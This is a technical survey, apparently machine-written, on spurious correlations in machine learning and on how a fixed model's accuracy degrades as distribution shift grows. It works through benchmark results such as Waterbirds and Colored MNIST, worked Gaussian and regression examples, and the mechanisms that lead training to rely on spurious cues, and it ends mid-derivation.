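# Spurious correlations and the loss of accuracy as distribution shift grows

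## Spurious features and the severity of a shift

A spurious correlation is a relation between a feature of the data and the correct answer that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. The usual example is a classifier that recognises cows by grass. People mostly photograph cows in pastures, so a model that has learned to associate green landscapes with cows gets most of its training pictures right but misses a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave this example as a thought experiment, with camels in deserts as the other class. A year earlier, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had reported a similar failure in a commercial image-tagging service. The service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for an animal on an Alpine pasture. For one beach scene with cows it returned only labels such as "water"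 and "seashore", and for another its closest label was "mammal".

Beyond these single pictures, Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at nine new ones with much the same animals. Error rose from 19.06% at the familiar locations to 41.04% at the new ones. Background is a likely cause, though probably not the only one, since lighting and camera type also differ from site to site. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, error fell at both sets of locations but was still more than twice as high at the new ones (19.56% against 8.14%). The problem remains, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs these images with others from the African savanna to test wildlife recognition across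 regions.

### Training data, test data and environments

A classifier learns from examples, each a pair of an input X (a photograph, say) and a label Y ("cow"). The training distribution is the probability distribution P(X, Y) that generates those examples. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

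where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. Nothing in the formula separates the shape of the cow from the grass. Either one lowers the average.

Fresh data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is the difference between the two distributions. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by adding a variable for the environment, which is one source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. A shift occurs when P(X, Y) differs between the training environment and the test environment. Variation between environments is often the only visible sign that a feature is unstable. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cow pictures show pasture and another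 where 90% do. Pooling and shuffling the two collections hides this difference.

A core feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same across the environments under consideration (many papers call it "invariant"). A spurious feature predicts the label in training but loses or reverses that relation under shift. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small numerical example. Let X₁ be a random quantity with variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1, so that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any value of σ². A regression on both gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, X₂ gets a weight of 0.91 to 0.95 and X₁ gets less than 0.1. The spurious feature X₂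 is the better predictor in training because it differs from Y only by noise of variance 1. But if a new environment changes how X₂ is generated, the predictions go wrong.

### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Researchers therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst, called worst-group accuracy.

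Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that in training 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, while the test set divides each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. A standard network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy, weighted to the training proportions, and 60.0% on its worst group. (Some of the original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.)

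Colored MNIST is built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but mismatched the colour in 20% and 10% of images in the two training environments and in 90% of images in the test environment. Because of the flipped labels, a model using only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, while one using only colour reaches 80 to 90% in training. An ERM model therefore learned colour, and scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test.

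### Spurious relative to what

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the distributions in which it is expected to work. Any correlation fails in some conceivable distribution, so every feature would be spurious if it had to work in all of them. Bell and Wang (2026) make this point in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and add that researchers rarely specify the distributions they have in mind. The same feature can count as reliable if "new conditions" means photographs from another city, but as spurious if it means photographs from another continent. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) restricts the term to correlations that fail under natural shifts. It gives a green stop sign as an example of an unnatural shift, so failing on green signs would not make red a spurious feature of stop signs.

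A feature can therefore be safe under a mild shift and spurious under a harsh one. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained models on clean and very slightly noisy digits, then tested them on increasingly noisy ones. Heat maps of which pixels mattered, which are only rough evidence, suggested that the ERM model relied on small local details. These details predicted the digit well until the noise corrupted them, at what Li and colleagues call a "breaking point". They found no general rule for where that point lies, but it seems to depend on the task and the kind of shift.

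The word "spurious" also has other senses. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. The correlation between tidal range and the brightness of the night sky is spurious in this sense, because the phase of the moon drives both. It is also stable, so brightness could be used to predict tidal range fairly well. Bell and Wang coded 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to spurious correlations, found in 126 papers, was that they fail to generalise. Other objections were that they are irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that they cause social or ethical harm (80), and that a human would not use them (53). Many papers gave more than one reason.

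Often all of these objections apply to the same feature, as with the metal token that technicians place on a patient during a chest X-ray. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that responded to this token, whose position varied by hospital. Other features are spurious in some senses but not others, and *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that some spurious features are benign, depending on how easily a model learns them. From here on, "spurious" means that a feature fails to generalise across a stated range of conditions, because that is the sense that matters to somebody who has to keep a model working. A feature can be spurious in this sense and do no harm if the model does not use it.

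### Covariate, correlation and diversity shift

Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), a distribution shift can change either factor. In a covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the rule from input to label, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A change in P(Y|X) is usually called concept shift.

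These definitions concern the whole input, but a spurious feature is only part of it, and its relation to the label can change while P(Y|X) does not. In Waterbirds, for example, a gull has the same label whatever its background, and only the mix of images changes between training and test. This is a covariate shift, yet a water background predicts the type of bird much less reliably in the test set than in training. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by analysis, finding that covariate shift alone is enough for a model to learn spurious features. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a similar case, a variant of Colored MNIST that ties colour to label by selecting images and keeps P(Y|X) fixed.

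In the original Colored MNIST, by contrast, the best prediction for the same image changes between training and test. A red digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1 about 96% of the time in the training environment where color and label mismatch in 10% of cases, but 25% of the time in the test environment.

For spurious features it is more useful to look at the features directly, as Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, do. They set aside the features that determine the label and consider the rest, z, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. Some values of z occur in only one of the two environments, and these produce diversity shift:

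½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values found in one environment only.

Other values occur in both but go with different labels. These produce correlation shift:

½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values found in both, with the sum running over labels y.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps feature values that are rare in either environment from counting for much.

Colour in Colored MNIST contributes only correlation shift, because red and green both occur in training and in the test. With the two colours and the two labels about equally common, the second formula reduces to the difference in mismatch rates, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the second training environment. The camera traps are close to the opposite case, because a new site brings scenery that no training image contains. Ye and colleagues estimated both kinds of shift for a range of datasets by training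 a network to tell the two environments apart and then comparing the distributions of the features it had learned. One kind of shift dominated in most datasets, and for the camera traps it was diversity shift. They also found a non-trivial correlation shift between the standard photograph benchmark ImageNet and its re-collection, ImageNet-V2, although people can hardly see a difference between the two.

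Papers name these shifts inconsistently. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) uses "covariate shift" for environment features absent from training, which is diversity shift in the terms above. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) apply "covariate shift" to OOD data in general, and their leading example is two classes that swap backgrounds.

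### Scales of severity

Shift severity is how far the test conditions lie from the training conditions on a stated scale. Plotting a fixed model's error or accuracy against severity gives a degradation curve. Li and colleagues observe that the degree of a shift "can be quantified in many ways" and require only that the numbers rank the conditions within one type of shift. In their experiments, severity is the strength of a corruption, either noise with a standard deviation rising from 0 to 0.8 in ten equal steps or rotation from 0 to 80 degrees. A ranking shows which of two conditions is more severe but not by how much, so the shape of the curve partly depends on the choice of scale.

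The natural way to measure the severity of a shift in a spurious cue is by how far the cue's correlation with the label has reversed. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tests models on Colored MNIST at rates of mismatch between colour and label of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. At 0.5, colour would carry no information about the label, and above 0.5 it predicts the wrong label more often than the right one.

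Another option is to count the affected examples. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a rate of bias-conflicting examples, those whose spurious feature disagrees with their label. In Waterbirds this rate is 5% in training and 50% in the test. For Colored MNIST it is the same as the mismatch rate. With corruptions, however, the share of affected examples and the strength of the corruption can vary separately, and a single figure for the amount of shift does not distinguish one badly fogged camera in ten from ten cameras with slightly dirty lenses. A count can also miss changes inside a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports a test that altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, which would not change a count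 of mismatched backgrounds. Most of the methods compared lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy.

Statistical distances, such as the two OoD-Bench quantities, may offer a more general way to measure the severity of a shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use optimal transport, which is roughly the least average distance the training inputs would have to move to become the test inputs. They also fix a flaw in the usual measure of concept shift. That measure averages the difference between the training rule and the test rule over a set of inputs, so it is undefined where only one of the two distributions has data. If every training image is a photograph, for example, the data don't determine the training rule for a pencil sketch. Chen and Xia instead use the transport plan to pair test inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones,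 and compare the labels in each pair. The resulting measure is well defined even when the distributions don't overlap, and it can be estimated from samples.

A distance of this kind depends on how one measures the gap between two inputs, whether in raw pixels or in a learned representation. It also does not account for which features a model uses, so two shifts of equal size can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Chen and Xia's bound on test error therefore depends on both the size of the shift and how sharply the model's output can change with its input.

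### What can strengthen under shift

Distribution shift does not change the correlation in the training data, which has already been collected, and it often weakens the correlation in the test data. The phrase "correlations strengthen under shift" is therefore wrong if taken literally. On Colored MNIST, with colours and labels balanced, the correlation coefficient between colour and label is 1 − 2m, where m is the mismatch rate, so it falls from 0.8 when m is 0.1 to zero when m is 0.5 and −0.8 when m is 0.9.

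As a shift grows, more of a model's learned features can become misleading, and each can do more harm. In Colored MNIST, a model that classifies by colour gets more test images wrong as the mismatch rate rises. The main support for the claim that more features become misleading is an argument by Teney and colleagues. They argue that improvements on familiar data carry over under the smallest shifts, such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. Under larger shifts, more features are likely to be spurious, and under extreme ones most of the predictive features are. They call this ordering "rather informal", and it rests on patterns of accuracy across datasets and a simple linear model, not on a count of the misleading features inside one network as the shift grew. Neither kind of growth is inevitable, because a large shift that doesn't affect the features a model relies on need not reduce its accuracy.

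## Calculating what a misleading feature costs as the shift grows

The accuracy a model loses to a misleading feature depends on how much weight the feature received in training and how far its relation to the label has shifted since. One can calculate this loss exactly if the data is simple enough. The examples below keep the trained model fixed and change only the test conditions. They show why accuracy falls faster as the shift grows and when this effect disappears, but their numbers are not forecasts for any real system.

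### A single cue that weakens and then reverses

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model has two inputs: a core feature c, which is y plus noise of variance 1, and a spurious feature s (the cue), which is a·y plus noise of variance 0.25. The noise terms are Gaussian and independent. In training a = 1, so the cue predicts the label better than the core feature does. The shift lowers a. At a = 0 the cue carries no information about the label, and at a = −1 it is as informative as in training but points to the wrong label.

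This is a one-dimensional version of the model analysed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). The best weight for a feature of this kind is twice its mean (for the label +1) divided by its variance, which gives 2 for the core feature and 8 for the cue. Only the ratio of the weights affects the decision, so the trained model computes the score c + 4s and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The cue gets its weight here because it adds information, but *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that training can favour a cue even when the core feature suffices by itself.

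Now take a test example with the label +1. Its score is 1 + 4a on average. The noise in the core feature adds 1 to the variance of the score and the noise in the cue adds 4² × 0.25 = 4, for a total of 5. The model is right when the score is above zero, which has probability

Φ((1 + 4a)/√5),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. By symmetry the accuracy is the same for the label −1. A model that uses only the core feature has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, whatever happens to the cue.

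| Cue strength a | Core feature and cue | Core feature alone | Approximate loss since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 98.7% | 84.1% | |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 84.1% | 8 points |
| 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% | 24 points |
| −0.5 | 32.7% | 84.1% | 35 points |
| −1 | 9.0% | 84.1% | 24 points |

The losses grow and then shrink, although a falls by the same amount each time. The scores of the +1 examples form a bell curve of constant width, and each drop in a shifts the curve down by the same distance. At first only the thin tail crosses zero, so few predictions change. Accuracy falls fastest when the peak crosses zero, at a = −0.25, where the model is right half the time. The rate of loss there is about twelve times the rate at a = 1. After that the losses shrink, because only the other tail is left to cross.

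The steepening therefore depends on a high starting accuracy. A model of this type that starts at 70% is already losing accuracy at 87% of its maximum rate, so its curve bends much less. For an accurate model, extrapolating from a mild shift can greatly underestimate the loss under a larger one. If we extend the 8-point loss between a = 1 and a = 0.5 in a straight line, we predict 83% accuracy at a = 0, but the model gets 67.3%.

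The two accuracy columns cross at a = 0.31. Using the cue improves accuracy until then, by which point the cue has lost more than two thirds of its strength. At a = 0 the cue is uninformative but not reversed, yet the model that uses it is 17 points less accurate than the one that doesn't, because it still multiplies what is now pure noise by four.

Accuracy can fall below 9.0%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a nonlinear predictor can look nearly optimal in training, even under an objective designed to exclude misleading features, and still have almost zero accuracy when the correlations reverse.

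### Several cues that reverse one at a time

In the first example one cue gets steadily worse, but a shift may instead spoil more and more of the features a model uses. We can model this by replacing the cue with five weaker ones, each equal to y plus noise of variance 1.25 in training. By the same rule, each gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 relative to the core feature. Together they are exactly as informative as the single cue was, so training accuracy is again 98.7%.

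Reversing one cue changes its average contribution to the score of a +1 example from +0.8 to −0.8. With k cues reversed, accuracy is therefore

Φ((5 − 1.6k)/√5),

which gives 98.7, 93.6, 79.0, 53.6, 26.6 and 9.0% as k goes from 0 to 5. The first reversal costs about 5 points and the fourth about 27, although every cue has the same weight. While most of the cues are intact they outvote the one that has failed. Each failure uses up some of this margin, and the later ones find little of it left.

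This illustrates the claim by Teney and colleagues that harsher shifts make more features spurious. They describe how a plot of many models' ID accuracy against their OOD accuracy changes as shifts get harsher. The mildest shifts produce a rising line, harsher ones produce a wide spread in OOD accuracy or a falling line, and the harshest produce low OOD accuracy for every model.

The five-cue example reproduces part of this ordering. The model that uses the cues is more accurate than the core-only model when none or one of them is reversed (93.6% against 84.1%) and less accurate from the second reversal on (79.0%). The example does not reproduce the last pattern, in which every model fails, because the core-only model stays at 84.1%. That pattern would require either that no candidate model relies mainly on the core feature or that the core feature itself stops predicting the label. More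 importantly, the example assumes that the number of reversed cues rises with severity, which is the point in question, so the ordering is best treated as a hypothesis.

*TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, offers some indirect evidence on how the losses from shifted features combine. Performance loss rises roughly linearly with the summed correlations of the shifted features (ρ = 0.74), so the loss tends to be larger when those features are more predictive. This trend is an average over models with considerable scatter, so it does not rule out an S-shaped curve for a particular model. It also doesn't show whether harsher shifts affect more features, because the experimenters choose which features to shift.

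Cues can also fail at random rather than in a fixed order. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) studies data with many spurious features that all match the label in training. Under the shift, each spurious feature independently takes a random value with probability p, so the shift grows with p. The paper's smallest example has three classes and a model that gives equal weight to two core features and three spurious ones. The model predicts the true class if at least one of the three spurious features still points to it. It can err only if all three point elsewhere, so the error grows with the cube of p, and doubling p makes the error eight times as large.

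They also trained networks on MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each image comes with 32 coloured patches that act as cues. The accuracy of one network at five values of p was:

| p | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.1% | 60.1% | 48.6% | 36.9% | 26.0% |

The steps are nearly even, at about 11 points each, but the curve had steepened before the first measurement. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the network lost at most 29 points between p = 0 and p = 0.70, or about 2 points for every 0.05, compared with 11 later on. The curve probably flattens again after the last measurement, since two more steps of 11 points would take accuracy to about 4%, well below the 10% that random guessing gets with ten digits.

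Spreading a model's reliance over many cues helps if the cues fail independently. Averaging the outputs of two such networks, which had learned different sets of patches, raised accuracy to 78.6% at p = 0.70 and 29.3% at p = 0.90. In the Gaussian examples, accuracy is 80.8% if the single strong cue is reversed in a random 20% of test examples, but 89.8% if each of the five weak cues is reversed independently with the same probability. The advantage disappears when all the cues fail together, as they might if a hospital replaced the scanner that produced them all.

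### Squared error

Accuracy has a floor, so its curve must flatten eventually. The squared error of a regression has no ceiling, and its curve can go on steepening. Let y now be a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the only feature be a cue equal to y + αn, where n is independent noise of variance 1. The shift makes the cue noisier by raising α. A model that multiplies the cue by a weight w has the average squared error

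(1 − w)² + w²α².

The first term is the error from the model shrinking y, and the second is the error from the noise left in its prediction. In training α = 0.5, so the best weight is 1/(1 + α²) = 0.8. As α changes under the shift, the weight stays at 0.8 and the error becomes 0.04 + 0.64α².

| α | Weight fixed at 0.8 | Weight refitted for this α | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
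| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The fixed model's error rises by 0.48, 0.80 and then 1.12 over equal steps in α. From α = 1.22 onwards, the model does worse than always guessing the mean. The refitted column separates two causes of this error. At α = 2, the feature is so noisy that even the best weight leaves an error of 0.80. The other 1.80 comes from keeping the old weight when the feature has become less reliable.

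This second part depends on how much the model relies on the cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures how much of a spurious correlation is learned by linear regression and by random-features models, which are networks with a fixed random first layer. It then tests the models on inputs whose spurious part is drawn independently of the core part. In both kinds of model, the out-of-distribution squared error and the amount of spurious correlation learned follow a similar trend.

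Because w²α² has no upper limit, a model that must tolerate any α has to give the cue a weight of zero. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes the general version for linear models, in which minimising the worst squared error over perturbations of any strength gives the causal coefficients. Anchor regression is a related but less strict method.

### Teney's theorem

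Real models have more than one feature, so Teney and colleagues study what happens in linear regression when a spurious feature is added to the others. In their data, the label is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and each spurious feature is the label plus noise whose size α differs between ID and OOD data. They prove that giving the model one more spurious feature lowers its ID error and, if α changes enough, raises its OOD error.

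The formula in the main text does not match the paper's definitions. It calculates OOD error with coefficients refitted on OOD data, so an extra feature could never raise the error. It also takes the differences in the wrong order. The appendix defines both errors with coefficients fitted on ID data, the only ones a deployed model would have. The result follows from those definitions in a short derivation.

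The ID half is a standard property of least squares. The larger model could give the new cue a weight of zero, so it cannot do worse than the smaller one. It does strictly better because the cue helps predict the part of y that the other features don't explain.

For the OOD half, write g for the part of the new model's prediction that comes from the old features, and w for the weight of the new cue y + αn. The model's error on an example is

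y − g − w(y + αn) = [(1 − w)y − g] − wαn.

The noise n is independent of everything in the square brackets. The average squared error is therefore A + w²α², where A is the average square of the bracket. Let B be the OOD error of the model without the new cue. If we hold the shift in the other features fixed, neither A nor B depends on α. So the larger model does worse as soon as

α² > (B − A)/w².

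Since w is not zero, there is always some α beyond which this holds.

Adding a core feature makes the example more realistic. Suppose the core feature accounts for half of the variance of y, so a model using it alone has an error of 0.50 on both ID and OOD data. Suppose also that the training data contains a cue with α = 0.5. A model fitted to both starts from the core prediction and moves two thirds of the way towards the cue. Its error is 0.056 + 0.444α², or 0.17 in training. At α = 1 the error is back to 0.50, so the cue no longer helps this model. At α = 2 the error is 1.83, more than three times the error without the cue.

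Refitting the coefficients at α = 2 would reduce the error to 0.44, slightly below the core-only model's 0.50. The degraded cue therefore still contains a little information, and the harm comes entirely from keeping the old weight. The proof in the appendix splits OOD error the same way, into the error that would remain after refitting and the extra error from using ID coefficients. The theorem concerns shifts in which adding a feature increases the extra error by more than it reduces the remaining error, which it always reduces.

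The cue hurts the model only if the shift is large enough. In this example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the cue less useful, but the model still does better with it than without it. The appendix states the condition as a large absolute change in α², but here only an increase can raise the error, since a cleaner cue lowers it. The theorem shows that ID and OOD performance can trade off even in a very simple model, but not how often real shifts are large enough to cause this. Teney and colleagues use experiments to address that question.

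### When the loss does not steepen

The steepening in these examples depends partly on how one measures the shift. Suppose that in the first example the cue never weakens gradually. It is either intact (a = 1) or fully reversed (a = −1), and severity is the share q of test examples in which it is reversed. The model is right on 98.7% of the intact examples and 9.0% of the reversed ones, so its average accuracy is

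98.7% − 89.7q percentage points.

Accuracy falls linearly, by about 9 points for each additional tenth of the examples that is reversed, and drops below the core-only model's 84.1% at q = 0.16. Worst-group accuracy stays at 9.0% whether the reversed examples make up 1% of the test or all of it, because they are a group of their own.

These results do not depend on the Gaussian noise. For a fixed model and any loss, the average loss on a mixture of two environments is the weighted average of the losses on each. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) builds a training method on this fact and plots the resulting lines for Colored MNIST against the probability of a label given the colour red. Models that rely less on colour have flatter lines. The accuracy of an idealised classifier that uses only colour is one minus the mismatch rate, so it falls below the 75% available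 from shape once the mismatch rate exceeds 0.25.

Two shifts with the same average cue strength can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts. If every cue falls to half strength, accuracy in the first example is 91.0%. If a quarter of the cues are reversed and the rest are unchanged, the average cue strength is also 0.5, but accuracy is 76.3%.

A noise experiment in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) varies the extent of a shift separately from its strength. It added impulse noise at ten levels to a region of each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the region was large, error rose sharply with the noise level and performance eventually collapsed, but when it was small, error stayed almost constant across all ten levels, presumably because enough of the picture stayed intact. The experiment used TENT, a method that adjusts a network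 to the test data as they arrive, so the model was not quite fixed and the curves are not pure degradation curves in the sense used here.

Whether a curve looks bent or straight can depend on the scale of its axes. The squared error in the one-cue regression steepens when plotted against α, the size of the noise, but is a straight line against α², the variance of the noise. Similarly, applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies in the first example (the probit scale) gives (1 + 4a)/√5, which is a straight line in a. A claim that "degradation accelerates" therefore needs to state what is plotted on each axis.

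How quickly performance appears to worsen also depends on the choice of loss. Many classifiers are trained on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the first example, the rate at which log loss rises as a falls is 8 times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That probability is tiny at first and approaches 1 as the cue reverses, so log loss steepens towards a straight line, while the model's accuracy on the same data has already begun to level off. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether the decline is slowing if one monitors log loss and the other monitors accuracy.

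A setting meant to control severity may not do so. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark that tests how language models and other methods generalise from unrepresentative samples, has several such settings, including one that amplifies a coefficient. More amplification generally led to more degradation in regression tasks, but there was no consistent trend in classification tasks. This is probably because changing one coefficient also alters the effective influence of other features, so the setting does not correspond to a single scale of severity.

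### Very distant inputs

A cue that reverses can push accuracy far below chance. When inputs instead become less like the training data, the outputs of many networks drift towards a constant prediction, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. That guess is the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier trained on log loss, and the mean for a regression with squared error.

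They tested this on eight image and text datasets, with several loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart and scored the test set by how easily the classifier did so. The networks' outputs tended to be closer to the constant on test sets with higher scores.

In their explanation, training inputs produce internal representations that line up with the main directions of each layer's weights. Inputs far from the training data line up less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks, these accumulate to something near the best constant guess. Kang and colleagues observed each of these steps in networks trained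 on digits and on CIFAR-10, and proved a related result for a simplified class of networks.

If outputs become completely constant, accuracy levels off at the share of the class that the model always picks, which is 10% for ten equally common classes and 50% for two. Squared error levels off at the variance of the labels, plus a term for any change in their mean. In the one-cue regression, it would level off at 1.00 instead of rising forever. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) propose a shift detector based on a weaker effect, a loss of confidence. The detector is for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a whole table of labelled examples as input and make predictions without further training. They argue that such a model is less certain of its predictions on shifted data than on familiar data.

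There are reasons not to count on this reversion. Kang and colleagues measured how close the outputs were to the constant, but small differences from it can still determine whether the network picks the right class. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause a mistake), and say they cannot yet predict when the reversion will occur. A spurious cue in an otherwise familiar picture is probably another exception. A picture of a cow on a beach contains sand and water, which are familiar from training, so there is no reason to expect their signal to fade.

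Some networks instead produce ever larger outputs. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, review the evidence for this in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend forever, and so do their formulas. The squared error therefore grows without limit if the true relation curves, and a classifier can become extremely confident far from any data.

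Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study how a network's outputs far from its training data are affected by layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values within a layer to a standard size. For infinitely wide networks, they prove that without this step some training sets lead to unbounded outputs, while a single such step anywhere in the network keeps the average output bounded for every training set. In small experiments with finite networks, the outputs of networks without the step continued the local trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. A bounded output can still be far from the mean, so the error may level off at a high value.

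These findings and those of Kang and colleagues concern different kinds of distance, which explains their apparent contradiction. The proofs of unbounded growth apply to inputs whose values keep increasing. Kang and colleagues mostly tested noisy, rotated or unfamiliar images, whose pixel values stay within a fixed range, and their theory also assumes inputs of limited size. Such inputs are more typical for a camera, but a table that includes an income or a laboratory measurement could quite possibly contain a value a hundred times larger than any in training.

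A model's losses under shift also depend on how it handles uncertainty. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a model classifying CIFAR-10 pictures could earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose 4 for a wrong one, or abstain for 0. They trained one model to predict the reward of each option. Its best constant guess is −3.5 for any class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the pictures became noisier, which limited its losses. A standard classifier has no constant guess that corresponds to abstaining, so it kept naming classes and lost more points as the shift grew.

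## Predicting which features a model will rely on

The losses in the examples above all depend on how much weight the cue received in training. In the Gaussian example it got that weight by adding information, but ordinary training also puts weight on the grass when the shape of the cow would be enough. (Label noise, as in Colored MNIST, is another cause of reliance.)

Nagarajan and colleagues studied why models rely on a spurious cue, using deliberately easy tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the cue takes only two values. They found two mechanisms, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew, that still lead a model to put weight on the cue. They also proved that, in these tasks, a linear model trained by gradient descent does not rely on the cue when neither skew is present.

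### Geometric skew

Geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier. This is the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Under some conditions, gradient descent approaches this classifier as training continues indefinitely.

If the core feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the cue matches the label in most but not all examples, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue, however rare the mismatches are. Weight on the cue would raise the scores of the majority, where cue and label agree, but lower the minority's scores by the same amount. The core weight would then have to grow to compensate.

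On real data such as handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, probably because a larger sample contains harder cases. The minority group is small, so small weights on the core features are enough to fit it. The classifier can then use the spurious cue for the majority and still classify the minority correctly.

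Suppose the cue is +2 or −2, and the core feature has a strength of 1 in the hardest majority example and 4 in the hardest minority example. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to score at least 1 on both examples. The max-margin classifier instead gives the core feature a weight of 0.4 and the cue a weight of 0.3, which halves the norm of the weights from 1 to 0.5. Both examples then score exactly 1, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. But if the cue reverses in the hardest majority example, that example's score falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier gets it wrong.

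Nagarajan and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority with core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the data that way. For a cue of +1 or −1, the weight on the cue lies roughly between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

When r is close to 0, the weight is at least about 1, so reversing the cue can turn a score of 1 into −1. When r is close to 1, the weight must be close to 0. For values of r in between, the bounds are loose. At r = 0.25, for example, the weight can be anywhere from 0 to 3.

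In one experiment, researchers passed MNIST digits through a fixed random layer with 50,000 outputs, which made the two classes linearly separable, and added a cue with two possible values. They varied how often the cue matched the label in training, from half of the examples to all of them, and made it indicate the wrong class in every test example. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the cue matched the label more often in training.

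### Statistical skew

At the start of gradient descent, every example has about the same loss and affects the weights about equally. If a spurious cue matches the label in a share p of the examples, the first updates to its weight are proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Later, as the predictions improve, the gradients shrink, so any correction is slow. Training may therefore stop before the model has corrected its early reliance on the cue.

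The dataset in which the core feature always equals the label shows this without any geometric skew. For a cue of +1 or −1 and a loss that decays exponentially with the score, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training process exactly. After training time t,

core weight + cue weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

core weight − cue weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

These are the scores of the majority and minority examples. They give the following ratios of cue weight to core weight:

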